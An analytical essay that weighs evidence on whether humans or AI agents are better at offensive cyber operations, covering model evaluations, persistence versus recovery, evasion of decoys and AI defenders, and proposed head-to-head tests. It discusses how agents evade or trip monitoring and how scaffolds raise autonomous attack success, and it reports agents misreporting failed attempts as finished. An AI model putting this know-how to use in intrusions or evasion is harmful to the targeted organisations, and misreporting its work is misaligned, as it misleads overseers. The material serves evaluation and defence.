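Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity and develop working exploits for them in many hardened, real-world critical systems. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from beginning to end, given only a general goal. FrontierCyber tests something close to the first condition, which is about finding flaws in many products. Zero Energy is a better test of the second, which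 is about completing an attack.

Astra's results on FrontierCyber don't satisfy the first condition. It found several zero-days in important software, but it failed most of the Medium and Hard challenges and all the Elite ones. The results on Zero Energy support the second condition, and according to A News, AISI's researchers said so. But the condition requires more than one hardened target, and Zero Energy is a single simulated network with some protections switched off. A strict reader could accept AISI's results and still think OpenAI gave the rating too early. OpenAI announced the rating three months before AISI published its results, so it must have relied on other evidence.

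Part of that evidence seems to be two tests reported in JOPR's *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. Expert testers ran Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser test, the model built a chain of exploits that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. In the operating system test, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account complete control of the machine.

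OpenAI's browser test comes closest to contradicting Irregular's findings. In Irregular's test, Astra broke into a browser only with the sandbox switched off, while in OpenAI's it also got past the sandbox. Both results can be true, since the testers may have used different browsers, versions and budgets, and neither "hardened" nor "fully hardened" has an agreed meaning. Irregular was also describing what it had observed, and a failure in one set of tests can't disprove a success in another. The results would conflict only if Astra had attacked the same browser with the same settings and comparable resources, and the testers had reported opposite results.

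JOPR's account doesn't explain how many attempts the two tests took or how much the expert testers helped. The amount of help matters because the first condition for a Critical rating requires the model to work without human intervention. If an expert chose the part of the browser to attack and rejected the unpromising ideas, the test would be better evidence of what people and agents can do together than of what agents can do alone. The account also doesn't make clear whether the flaws in the operating-system chain were new or already public.

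OpenAI's commercial interest is less clear than Hack The Box's or Alias Robotics'. A frightening rating advertises a powerful model, but it also obliges the company to restrict what it sells. OpenAI limited access to Astra's full cyber abilities before releasing the model. I think the rating is a sincere judgement that Astra can sometimes defeat hardened targets, though outsiders can only partly check the evidence. Irregular's results are evidence against reading "Critical" as meaning that it usually can.

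### A test that would settle the question

To test whether people still have an advantage in these attacks, an evaluator would have to give people and agents the same targets and make sure that nobody had planted a route. The targets would need current updates and all their normal protections. Separate teams should build them, because one team tends to repeat its mistakes, and an attacker who found a repeated mistake could use it to enter every network. Before anyone starts, an independent team should also check that the barriers work as intended. Such a check might have caught Zero Energy's router error.

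AISI plans to do part of this. Mathur reports that the next version of Zero Energy will isolate its internal systems more strongly and have two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. The two positions would let AISI measure the ability to get in separately from the ability to continue once inside. If AISI also invited several teams of experienced attackers to start from both positions, it would have the first direct comparison of humans and AI agents on a hardened network with no known route.

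Two weeks, as in a long penetration test, would be a reasonable time limit for the human teams. GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours is about a working week for a person, and GPT-6.2 Astra's is about two working days. The human teams should work without AI, in a place where the evaluator can enforce this, and the agents should work without people. A third group of mixed teams would show what people and agents add to each other's work.

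Afterwards, experts should review every successful attack and record which steps used a published exploit, a known flaw, a new flaw or a mistake specific to that network. Otherwise an agent that remembered an old exploit would get the same credit as one that discovered a new flaw. The evaluator should also record failures carefully. If neither people nor agents reach the goal, there may be no route, and the attempt doesn't show which of them is better.

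Only networks on which one side succeeds and the other fails can show whether people or agents are better. If they were equally good, each such network would be as likely to favour one as the other, and six out of six would favour the same side by chance about 3% of the time. Six is therefore roughly the smallest number of disagreements that could be convincing. An evaluator would have to build more than six networks, because people and agents would both succeed on some and both fail on others. Zero Energy alone took five months to build. Using real products, as FrontierCyber does, would take less work, and Irregular already has 226 challenges on which to compare GPT-6 Astra with skilled people. The 140 that Astra failed would be the most informative to start with.

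## Recovering after repeated failure

The second claimed human advantage is in recovery, which means working out why an attempt failed and changing the plan. Suppose an intruder at the accountancy firm tries a stolen password on the payroll server, and the server rejects it. Entering it again or trying a hundred others would be persistence. The intruder would be recovering if they realised that the password's owner had left the firm and looked for a colleague's account instead. Agents are better at persistence because they don't get tired and each attempt takes them little effort, though even this depends on the scaffold. In the university test by Lin and colleagues, three of the existing agents stopped within two hours.

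Most tests record only whether an attacker reached the goal, so a high score could come from either persistence or the ability to recover from failure. How far an attacker can get through persistence alone depends on the consequences of each failure.

### How far persistence can go

Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that ten tries all fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 97% of the time. An attacker with a 60% chance per try needs four tries to do as well. If failed tries carry no penalty, the weaker attacker loses only a little time.

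Now suppose that each failure might end the attack because somebody notices it. If p is the chance of success on each try and d is the chance that a failure ends the attack, an attacker who never stops voluntarily succeeds with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

| Success per try | Chance that a failure ends the attack | Success with unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 68% |
| 60% | 20% | 88% |
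| 30% | 5% | 90% |
| 60% | 5% | 97% |

Making more than five attempts hardly helps the attacker in the first row, who would already have a 64% chance of success with five. To do much better, this attacker has to choose better attempts or fail less noticeably, and both usually require some understanding of the target.

The formula also applies to other reasons for stopping. A person might have a 20% chance of giving up after each failure, and an agent might have a 20% chance of mistaking a failure for a success and reporting that it has finished. Either would lower the first attacker's success rate to 68%, even with nobody watching.

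Defenders can change whether an agent or a person is more likely to break in. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of tries and never gives up, while a person succeeds on 60% but has a 20% chance of giving up after each failure. If no one is monitoring the network, the agent has a 97% chance of succeeding within ten tries, and the person has an 88% chance. If defenders also catch the intruder after 20% of failures, the agent's chance drops to 68%, and the person's drops only to 81%.

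All these figures assume that each attempt has an independent chance of success. If the agent's method always works on 30% of targets and never works on the others, it will succeed on 30% of targets however many times it tries. To recover from failure on one of the other targets, an attacker has to find a method that doesn't fail for the same reason.

Persistence can replace judgement when attempts are varied, take little time or money and go unnoticed, and when the attacker can easily tell whether one has worked. Searching for flaws in a copy of a program on one's own computer often meets these conditions, but guessing passwords on a bank's login page that locks the account after five wrong tries does not.

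### The review of 111 studies

The broadest evidence that agents recover badly is a review of 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026 by five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino. Help Net Security's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* reports that agents could handle separate stages of a penetration test but often lost track of passwords, accounts and routes between stages. They acted on information that was out of date or recorded under the wrong account. They also took plausible output as proof that an action had worked, passed their errors on to other tools and agents, and reran earlier probes.

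These mistakes make recovery harder because the agent starts from a false account of what happened. If it has recorded a receptionist's password as the manager's, it may conclude when the login fails that the manager has changed the password. The reviewers traced most failures in lateral movement (getting from one machine to another inside a network) to an outdated picture of the network. They recommend that the model that carries out an action should not be the only judge of whether it worked. In the formula, an independent check would lower the chance that the agent stops because it wrongly believes it has succeeded.

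However, a list of agents' mistakes doesn't show that people make fewer of them. Most of the evidence came from contests, deliberately vulnerable applications and laboratory networks, and Help Net Security mentions only one comparison with human professionals, on a live university network. The selection of studies is also hard to check, because the reviewers did not keep their exact searches or complete records of what they excluded. They used ChatGPT to help find and screen studies, though people made the final decisions.

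Help Net Security does not say which models the 111 studies used, and studies published in 2026 may have tested much older models. The two results it highlights both came from models that others have since overtaken.

### PentestEval

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a 31% success rate on complete attacks. It also tested nine language models on separate stages of an attack, using 12 vulnerable web systems modelled on real incidents. For each stage, the model received the experts' answers to the previous one, so an early mistake could not lower its later scores.

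| Stage | Average score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| Gathering possible weaknesses | 0.29 |
| Discarding those that don't apply | 0.55 |
| Choosing what to attack next | 0.25 |
| Writing an exploit that works | 0.26 |
| Repairing a broken exploit | 0.60 |

The high score for repairing exploits is limited evidence that the models recovered well from failure. The test used 36 exploits with syntax errors, and a repair counted as successful if the exploit ran without errors, whether or not the attack worked. The model received the error message and had up to five rounds of revision. These conditions were close to ideal for persistence, since failure was harmless and the message often pointed to the cause.

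Choosing what to attack next is closer to recovery, because the model had to consider how the target responded to the previous step. The average score was 0.25, almost the same as the 0.245 from ranking weaknesses by a standard severity rating, which ignores the situation. The models tended to judge each weakness separately and overlook that the attacker had to use some weaknesses before others became reachable. However, the score measures agreement with experts and falls to zero if the model's top choices don't overlap with theirs, so a workable plan that the experts ranked lower would have scored badly.

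For complete attacks, the researchers ran each system three times on each of the 12 targets. Two automated systems each succeeded in 11 of 36 runs (31%). One was a simple pipeline that passed the result of each stage to the next and could not go back, so it had little chance of recovering from a bad plan. Its success rate rose to 50% when the researchers supplied the experts' list of possible weaknesses, to 53% with the experts' shortlist of those that applied, and to 67% with the experts' choices of what to attack. The pipeline therefore had trouble both finding the right weaknesses and choosing among them, and a third of its runs failed even with the experts' choices.

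The other system was an automated version of PentestGPT, an assistant that suggests steps for a person to carry out. When three human experts carried out its suggestions themselves, 14 of 36 runs succeeded (39%). The difference of three runs is too small to show that the experts helped. They were also following the assistant's plan, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would have recovered with their own.

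All the complete attacks used GPT-4o, a model from 2024 that averaged only 1.7 of 32 steps on The Last Ones. The researchers submitted the paper in December 2025, and by the time it was accepted in October 2026, the model behind the 31% figure was more than two years old. The study also doesn't provide a human success rate for comparison. Three testers worked on each target until they broke in, so the design guaranteed that they would succeed every time.

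### What a scaffold can remember

The second result comes from *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), which tested an agent of the same name, built to attack networks of many machines, on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. The agent obtained at least one key machine or piece of data in 37 of the networks, while the best rival system did so in 3. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4, so the difference can't be due to the model.

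In the rival system, the model typed its own commands. It wasted effort on irrelevant tasks, got commands wrong and had trouble keeping control of machines it had taken over. Its working memory also filled with output from earlier commands. In Incalmo, the model chooses a general task, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and specialised programs carry it out. Other programs track the network, the possible routes and the machines the agent controls. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than 15 dollars.

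A scaffold therefore seems able to reduce several of the failures in the review from California. An agent doesn't need to remember which passwords it has tried if it has an accurate record of them. Even Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller and older model, could successfully attack most of the networks when it ran in Incalmo.

A later test supports the same conclusion. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) compares models working alone with the same models in a scaffold that keeps a running estimate of the network's state. The test used a practice network built around Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. The models covered 21% to 54% of 14 categories of attack technique on their own and 96% to 100% in the scaffold. The paper evaluates its own tool, and covering a category of technique is not the same as completing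 an attack, so the size of the improvement needs independent confirmation.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), an analysis of 28 systems, found that reported completion rates ranged from single digits with simple prompts to 40–80% with more elaborate designs. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the analysis distinguishes failures of ability from errors in planning and keeping track, and proposes an agent that considers task difficulty when planning. Such an agent might recover sooner because it could use its estimate of difficulty to decide to leave a route before using up its budget.

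Incalmo is weaker evidence that agents can recover without human judgement. People chose the general tasks available to the model and built good security practice into the programs that carry them out, so some of the skill an expert would use after a failed command was already in the software. The attacks also relied on known kinds of vulnerability. The 37 successes count networks, not attempts, and Singer and colleagues measured the success rate for single attempts separately. Still, an attacker who obtains such a scaffold doesn't need the expertise that went into it.

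### What models do with a larger budget

A larger token budget is the simplest way to make an agent more persistent. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on AISI's ranges by up to 59%, and that the operator needed no particular technical skill for this gain. The 59% is a relative increase. Claude Opus 4.6, which improved by about that much, went from an average of 9.8 steps of The Last Ones to about 16.

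The paper found that the number of steps completed rose with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of steps. At that rate, Opus 4.6 would have needed roughly ten times as many tokens again to match the 22 steps that Mythos Preview averaged with 100 million, and hundreds of times as many to average all 32. The pattern may not hold that far, particularly because the last steps take experts longer, but it shows how many extra tokens a weaker model can need to match a better one through persistence.

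A longer run also gives an agent more chances to recover, so these results don't show which ability improved. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* provides more direct evidence from tests outside security. AISI researchers and their colleagues gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, large budgets and up to 999 chances to submit an answer to each task. In one version, the models learned after each submission whether it was correct. The researchers ended a run if a separate model judged at least three consecutive answers to be equivalent.

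Many runs that never reached a correct answer ended in this way. The paper's figures imply the following shares for the four tests in which answers were simply right or wrong:

| Test | Failed runs that ended in repetition |
|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 61% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 86% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 99% |

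After being told that their answers were wrong, the models kept submitting essentially the same ones. This is strong evidence that agents can persist without recovering, but the test had no human participants, and people might also return to a favourite wrong answer. The command-line tasks, which are the closest to hacking, had the lowest share of repeated answers. One likely reason is that a command usually produces output that suggests what to try next, while the response "incorrect" gives no information about the cause.

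Telling the models whether they were right still helped. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions raised their success rate by 25 percentage points with this feedback and only 9 points without it. An intruder on a live network often gets poorer feedback, because a system may reject a request without explaining why.

The researchers also compared one long run with ten shorter ones with the same total budget. A model that gets stuck on a bad idea should benefit from starting afresh. On TerminalBench, splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 66% to 72%, but newer models generally gained less. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Newer models may get stuck less often, or make better use of what they learned earlier in a run. But the FrontierMath comparison used only 12 tasks, and models that solve more at the first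 attempt have less to gain from further attempts.

According to a commentary in SC Media, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, and most of the more than 17,000 actions they took achieved nothing.

### CyScenarioBench

Newer models have made rapid progress on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios that Irregular designed to test planning, adaptation and recovery from intermediate failures. The average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no earlier OpenAI model had solved. Excluding the scenario it never solved, its average success rate was about 66%.

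Better recovery probably contributed to this increase, but an attacker can also complete more scenarios by making fewer mistakes. Suppose a scenario has 20 equally difficult steps and the attacker cannot recover from a failure. Raising the success rate per step from 93.7% to 97.4% would increase the chance of completing the scenario from 27% to 59%. An improvement of this size per step is plausible, because the success rate on Irregular's short network-attack tasks rose from 94% to 100% between the same two models.

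To separate the two explanations, Irregular would have to report how often each model made a serious mistake and how often it still reached the goal afterward. For example, if GPT-5.6 Sol reached the goal after 10% of its serious mistakes and Astra after 40%, Astra would be better at recovering. If the rate were 10% for both, Astra's improvement would come from making fewer mistakes.

AISI reports that the Astra models tested hypotheses and repaired their own tools on Zero Energy, which is more direct evidence of recovery. AISI's account describes behaviour without giving a rate, but it shows that GPT-4o's low scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

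### People after failure

People have sometimes helped agents that were stuck. In the contest studied by Tang and colleagues, an agent solved one challenge only after an experienced person told it to study a program's code instead of trying to run it. At NeuroGrid, 0ca had to encourage agents to try something else when they gave up. In *AutoPenBench* (2025), a set of 33 security tasks, agents completed 21% of the tasks on their own and 64% with human help. But these tasks first appeared in 2024, so that gap comes from an early generation of agents.

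But people can notice that an agent is stuck more easily than they can notice it about their own work. Professionals can get stuck too. In the university test, the six who gave up on the older server when its page would not load already knew how to exploit its flaw. They needed only a different tool to reach it, so this was a failure to recover.

Fatigue should also put people at a disadvantage, but how much depends on how long they have. In the commentary on Hugging Face, David Mytton, chief executive of the company Arcjet, asserts that a human attacker could not sustain so many failed actions for days, but he cites no study of human attackers. A person working alone in a 72-hour contest has to sleep, while a team can take turns and a criminal can return next month. A break might even help people recover, because a bad idea may be easier to abandon after a night's sleep. Studies of agents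 make a similar comparison between long runs and fresh starts.

Gus Hamilton found that the risk of failure falls more steeply for people than for agents as a task goes on. This would fit the view that people recover better, but Zhao's objection about mixtures of easy and hard tasks applies here too.

An evaluator could avoid this problem by making people and agents fail in the same way. The test network would have two routes to the goal. Once an attacker had made progress along one, the evaluator would close it, perhaps by changing a password, then record how many more times the attacker tried it, whether the attacker correctly identified what had changed, and whether the attacker found the other route. An attacker would have recovered, rather than merely persisted, if their next attempt was more likely to succeed than retrying the closed route or choosing a new action at random.

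The reviewers in California have called for tests of how agents recover when passwords, networks and defenders change. Including skilled people in such a test would provide the missing comparison between humans and agents. The evaluator should run it once where failures have no consequences and once where each failure has a fixed chance of ending the attack. If agents won the first version and people won the second, as in the invented example, both sides would be right, because the better attacker would depend on whether the target tolerates failed attempts.

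## Staying unnoticed and judging a live target

The third claimed human advantage is tacit operational knowledge picked up on the job. It matters most on an actively defended network. Suppose an intruder has taken over a receptionist's account at the accountancy firm but has not yet reached the payroll server.

An experienced intruder would consider what might raise an alarm. Nobody will notice if the receptionist's account opens the appointment book at ten in the morning, but monitoring software may alert someone if it tries to log in to every server at three in the morning. The intruder has to know the software's rules and also guess what is normal at this particular firm. For example, half the staff may be logging in at three in the morning in the week before the tax deadline.

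The intruder would also watch for traps. A file called "passwords" on a shared drive could belong to a careless employee, or it could be a decoy. Decoys are fake files, logins or machines that no honest user has a reason to touch, so touching one alerts the defenders to an intruder. A decoy that imitates a whole machine or service is called a honeypot.

The intruder must also judge what is worth taking. The shared drive may hold ten years of client files, and each file copied increases the risk that someone notices. An intruder who knows how accountancy firms work would look for the list of bank details and leave the rest.

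### Learning from text and from practice

Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security vendor Horizon3, argues that language models lack this kind of knowledge. In an interview with Kantrowitz, which Horizon3 sponsored, he said that models learn from public information, hacking contests and practice ranges, but from very little data about networks in real use. He thinks this is why they do well in laboratories and badly on actively defended networks.

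Useful text about staying unnoticed is probably also scarce because the victim of a quiet, successful intrusion doesn't know about it and the intruder has good reason not to publish. Most public accounts describe intrusions that somebody caught, so a model that learned from them would learn more about mistakes than about how to avoid them.

But agents can learn from practice instead of text. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets an agent attack practice networks thousands of times and rewards the attempts that work. An agent trained this way could soon have attacked more networks than any person has in a career. Hack The Box's *Continuous AI evaluations* suggests using detailed records from practice ranges to guide this kind of training.

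But an agent learns only what the practice network rewards. If setting off alarms there has no consequences, the agent has no reason to learn to avoid them, and it may learn to prefer noisy methods because they are often quicker.

AISI uses its ranges for testing, not training, but the agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms and nobody responded to them, which has limited what the tests can show. An agent that sets off many alarms under these conditions may be unable to work quietly, or it may have had no reason to try.

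Some operational knowledge described as tacit can also be written down. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested two versions of an agent on networks that contained honeypots. Both used the same models and tools, but the researchers told only one of them which signs give common honeypots away. The informed version correctly identified 97% of the honeypots and very rarely mistook the real service for one, while the other version identified 19%.

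The two versions saw these signs about equally often, so the uninformed agent had the evidence but didn't know what it meant. A beginner might take several years on the job to learn how to read such signs, while the informed agent learned it from written instructions.

However, the honeypots in this test were well-known free ones, and other researchers had already published the signs that identify them. A firm can avoid this problem by building its own honeypots. The result shows that agents can apply operational knowledge once someone has written it down, but not that they can work it out for themselves.

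### Evasion scores

Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that evasion is improving more slowly than other skills. Irregular gave Astra and its predecessor 22 short tasks in three fields:

| Field | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once. Because it never failed in the first two fields, the two it never solved must have been evasion tasks. If there were seven evasion tasks, for example, Astra succeeded on the other five about 73% of the time.

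One would expect these scores if agents rarely practise on networks where noisy activity is penalised. But Irregular doesn't describe the evasion tasks or report how skilled people do on them. If people scored 40%, agents would already be better than people at evasion, even though they had stopped improving. There were also few evasion tasks, so a gain on one could have hidden a loss on another.

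### What the 92% figure measures

Antani also claimed that an expert human hacker clicks on decoys 37% of the time and AI 92% of the time. The figures come from a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton of Horizon3, which the company summarises in *Hacking the Hackers* (2026). The 92% figure applies only to the four models that clicked on decoys most often, and the average for all the models was 78.5%.

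The researchers showed 21 language models 174 samples of what an intruder might see, such as file listings and web server logs. The models marked the lines they would attack and the lines they thought were traps, but did not act on them. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) points out that the models answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. The study therefore tests first impressions, not how an agent behaves during an attack.

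The figure for humans comes from an earlier study with 47 participants. Antani calls them experts, but Cordeiro and colleagues describe them as contest players and professionals.

The models also found real flaws more often than people did:

| Marked for attack | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Traps | 37% | 78.5% |
| Real flaws | 44% | 77.6% |

If the two rows are comparable, people and models differed mainly in how readily they attacked, and much less in how well they could tell a trap from a real flaw. People marked real flaws seven percentage points more often than traps, while models marked both about equally often. People seem to have been slightly better at telling the two apart, but comparing 92% with 37% greatly exaggerates this advantage, because a participant who marked nothing would have avoided every trap.

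Caution would still be useful in a real attack, because opening one decoy can end the attack, while overlooking one flaw usually doesn't. When a model noted in its reasoning that something was a trap, it still attacked it 73% of the time. The people were more careful, although they too were answering a questionnaire, where setting off a trap has no consequences and attacking one might be reasonable.

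Horizon3 concludes that greater ability doesn't help a model resist traps, but newer models may be improving. In its data, Claude Opus 4.6 took the bait 92% of the time, Opus 4.7 77% and Opus 4.8 73%. The rate also fell from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5. Two model families are too few to establish a trend, and even Opus 4.8 took the bait about twice as often as people.

### Agents among decoys

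Tests with working agents give better evidence. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, had ten models carry out a total of 951 attacks on a practice network in Amazon's cloud. The agents gained administrative control in 14 minutes on average. But in 95.9% of the successful attacks, the agent had already touched a decoy. The median warning came eight minutes before the agent's first critical action.

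A later experiment, reported in Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), added nine kinds of trap designed to waste an agent's time or mislead it. Agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs when the network had only ordinary decoys, but in only 13 of 70 with all nine kinds of trap added. GPT-6 Astra accounted for eight of those 13, in ten runs. The traps increased its average working time from nine minutes to 81, and it completed fewer than half as many objectives. Four of the other six models reached no objectives in a combined 40 runs with the traps.

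One of the traps was a fake security report that labelled the real targets as decoys. The four weakest models had reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs without the added traps, but in only two of 40 with the fake report. Some of the agents believed the report and left the real targets alone, whereas the models in Horizon3's study were too eager to attack. An experienced intruder might have doubted the report, because a firm would have little reason to leave a list of its traps where an intruder could find it.

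Tracebit tested no people, so it is unclear how many would have seen through the report. It also left out runs that ended in refusals or technical failures. The company says more capable models are harder to deceive. This claim is fairly credible because it doesn't help Tracebit sell decoys, and Astra's results support it.

Decoys affect people too. In a study of 130 professional attackers, summarised by Cordeiro and colleagues, those who were told there might be decoys made less progress and put in more effort, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys. Tracebit reports that a similar warning can sharply reduce full compromises by AI models.

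As hrbrmstr notes, this seems to conflict with Horizon3's study, in which models that suspected a trap usually attacked it anyway. The two tests differed in their instructions, decoys and surroundings, and nobody yet knows which difference matters. Perhaps suspicion changes an agent's behaviour only when the agent has to act.

An agent can also avoid a decoy without any judgement. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) reports that a small model ignored every decoy in two runs because it had already found a real leaked key. In a later experiment, a decoy replaced the leak, and an even smaller model used it in 19 of 20 runs. If an agent rarely touches decoys, it may therefore only have found something better first.

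### Agents against AI defenders

Someone has to respond to the alarms that decoys raise. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) pitted attacking agents against AI defenders that could monitor a network, investigate alerts and shut an intruder out. The attacker always ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and was told to imitate one of five well-known hacking groups linked to governments. The defender ran on the same model or on a smaller one from Alias Robotics, where several of the researchers work.

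The researchers tested every combination of the five groups and two defenders on two cyber ranges, 20 runs in total. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours. On a simulated company network of about 20 machines, the attacker won all ten runs and took over two to 12 machines. On a military range of about 15 machines, it won none.

The researchers saw no attempts by the attacking agents to disguise traffic or remove traces, although some of the groups the agents were imitating are known for doing so. Scanning and password guessing usually gave the attackers away, after eight minutes in the fastest case and about two hours in the slowest. According to the paper's text, the defender never noticed the attacker in three runs, but its table lists four such runs.

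In eight of the ten runs on the company network, however, the attacker took over software that the defender used to manage the machines, so its commands looked like routine administration. Balassone and colleagues call this emergent stealth, though the agents may have chosen the software simply because it gave them a lot of control.

Early detection made little difference. The defender noticed one attacker after eight minutes, but it still took over 12 machines, including the defender's own. Changing preset passwords before the attack was the most effective defence on the company network. On the military range, barriers between parts of the network contained the attackers, including one that the defender never noticed.

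These results weaken the claim that an intruder needs stealth, because noisy agents won half the runs against active defenders. But the defenders were not very good. One locked itself out of its own systems, and another caused five incidents by securing the network too aggressively. A competent human team might have done better after the same eight-minute warning.

The failures on the military range are also hard to interpret. In earlier tests by some of the same researchers, an AI attacker needed about 48 hours to take over that range even with no defender, compared with four for the company network. Five and a half hours may have been too short for any attacker, quiet or noisy. The researchers disagree that time was the problem, because the agents had run out of ideas and begun repeating their scans well before the end.

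In AISI's test of its own research platform, how much of an autonomous agent's activity was detected depended on the defender's equipment. The test used a copy of the platform with the same detection systems as the real one. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity. A more advanced system detected some of the aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to obtain other permissions and unexpected network traffic.

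A firm with only the basic system would have detected neither a skilled spy nor a clumsy agent. An alert security team with the better system might have caught the agent. There was no human attacker for comparison, so it is unclear whether a person would have triggered fewer alerts.

### Choosing what to take

Judging what is worth taking is the least tested of the three skills, because evaluators usually tell the agent what to look for. On Zero Energy, for example, the models had to obtain one particular secret.

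AISI's test of its platform provides some indirect evidence. The models rated the severity of each problem they reported. An experienced engineer found that when the models had only read the source code, many of the problems were less serious than rated or impossible to exploit, and some were deliberate design choices. An intruder who relied on these ratings would waste time on worthless targets and might raise an alarm in the process. But the engineer knew the system well, and an outsider with years of experience might have made some of the same mistakes.

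An agent's scaffold can provide some help with these choices. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave agents a limited budget and a mixture of real machines and honeypots. Whenever an agent suspected a honeypot, it had to decide whether to continue. The agents used their budgets effectively when a rule based on a honeypot detector guided this decision. The rule helps an agent avoid worthless machines, but it doesn't help it identify which of a bank's million files a thief could sell.

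### Who does the work in real intrusions

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign it called GTG-1002. According to *Hacking the Hackers*, an AI agent carried out 80% to 90% of the attack on its own. That figure is a poor guide to who exercised judgement. For example, if a person spends one hour choosing the victims and deciding what to steal while an agent spends nine hours breaking in, the agent has done 90% of the work even though the person made the decisions that require the most experience.

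A year later, Google reported that some attackers had handed a whole stage of their work to an AI agent. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes a system that looked for flaws in web applications after their makers announced fixes, then wrote and launched exploits. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop".

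A person probably still chose the kind of target, since the victims suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Human intruders don't always have good operational judgement either. This operator left the server that ran the system exposed, with its scripts and stolen data on it.

Google also found criminals and suspected spies using freely available attack agents. These agents can exploit simple flaws and change tactics in response to the target, but they "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Google expects them to become stealthier as the models and tools improve.

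This is the best evidence from real intrusions that agents are noisier than skilled people. But the record includes only intrusions that someone noticed, so it would miss any quiet agent and the most careful human intruders. The attackers also used tools built for security testing, where the client has usually agreed to the noise.

Attackers who rely on agents also have to check the agents' output. After developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of exploits that didn't work appeared online. Google attributes a large number of such false claims to language models. An intruder who tried several of these exploits on a monitored server would gain nothing and risk raising an alarm each time.

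### When speed makes stealth unnecessary

An intruder who raises an alarm can still succeed by finishing before the defenders respond. The outcome depends on how much work remains after the first alarm and how quickly the defenders act.

Suppose an agent always raises an alarm eight minutes before reaching its goal. A skilled person raises no alarm in 60% of attacks, but in the others needs two more hours after the alarm. If both would succeed every time without any response, their success rates would be:

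| Defenders respond after | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 100% | 100% |
| One hour | 100% | 60% |
| One minute | 0% | 60% |

A human has an advantage over an AI agent only against the fastest defenders. If the defending team takes an hour to respond, working quickly helps an attacker more than avoiding detection does.

Many defenders are slow. Antani says that half of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers already exploit remain unrepaired two months after the warning. Google's incident responders investigated several cases in 2026 in which intruders used a victim's cloud account to run AI models. The charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, and in the worst cases reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. Such heavy use is hardly stealthy, but the intruders still had time to profit from it.

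Faster responses would reduce this advantage. In Tracebit's first experiment, the median warning came eight minutes before the first critical action, so a team that always responded within eight minutes would have acted in time after about half of the warnings. Software can respond much faster. In a small laboratory test, Ghifiardi connected a decoy to an automatic lockout, which refused an intruder's first data request about 0.3 seconds after they logged in to the decoy.

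Automatic lockouts can also shut out honest users. In one of Ghifiardi's experiments, a legitimate agent that already had a valid key found the decoy key, used it and lost its access. A bank that locks out its own payment system every few weeks may decide to have a person review each alarm before any lockout, and the delay would help a fast intruder. Traps that slow agents down, like those that kept Astra busy for 81 minutes, could give the reviewer more time.

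Speed is also less useful for some goals. An intruder who wants one document can take it and leave, even if the alarm goes off a minute later, but a spy who wants to read a bank's email for a year has to stay unnoticed the whole time. A thief who changes a client's bank details at the accountancy firm also needs the change to go unnoticed until the next payday. Any human advantage in stealth is therefore greatest in long-term spying and slow fraud, which current tests hardly cover.

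### Putting people and agents in front of the same defenders

To test whether people or agents are better at staying unnoticed, an evaluator would need skilled people and agents to attack the same kind of network while a human security team was on duty. The network should have simulated staff doing ordinary work, because an intruder can't blend in where nothing else is happening. The defenders shouldn't know when an attack will begin or whether the attacker is a person or an agent.

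Both groups of attackers should receive the same instructions about stealth, and an attempt should end when the defenders shut the attacker out. AISI could run this comparison on the defended ranges it plans, if it also recruited human attackers.

The network should contain decoys as well as real targets that look suspicious, so that an attacker couldn't do well by attacking everything or avoiding everything. To test what attackers think is worth taking, the evaluator could hide documents of different value among thousands of others, ask independent experts to price them beforehand, and give the attackers only a general aim. The evaluator should record the time of the first alarm, how long the attacker needed afterwards, and the total value of what the attacker took.

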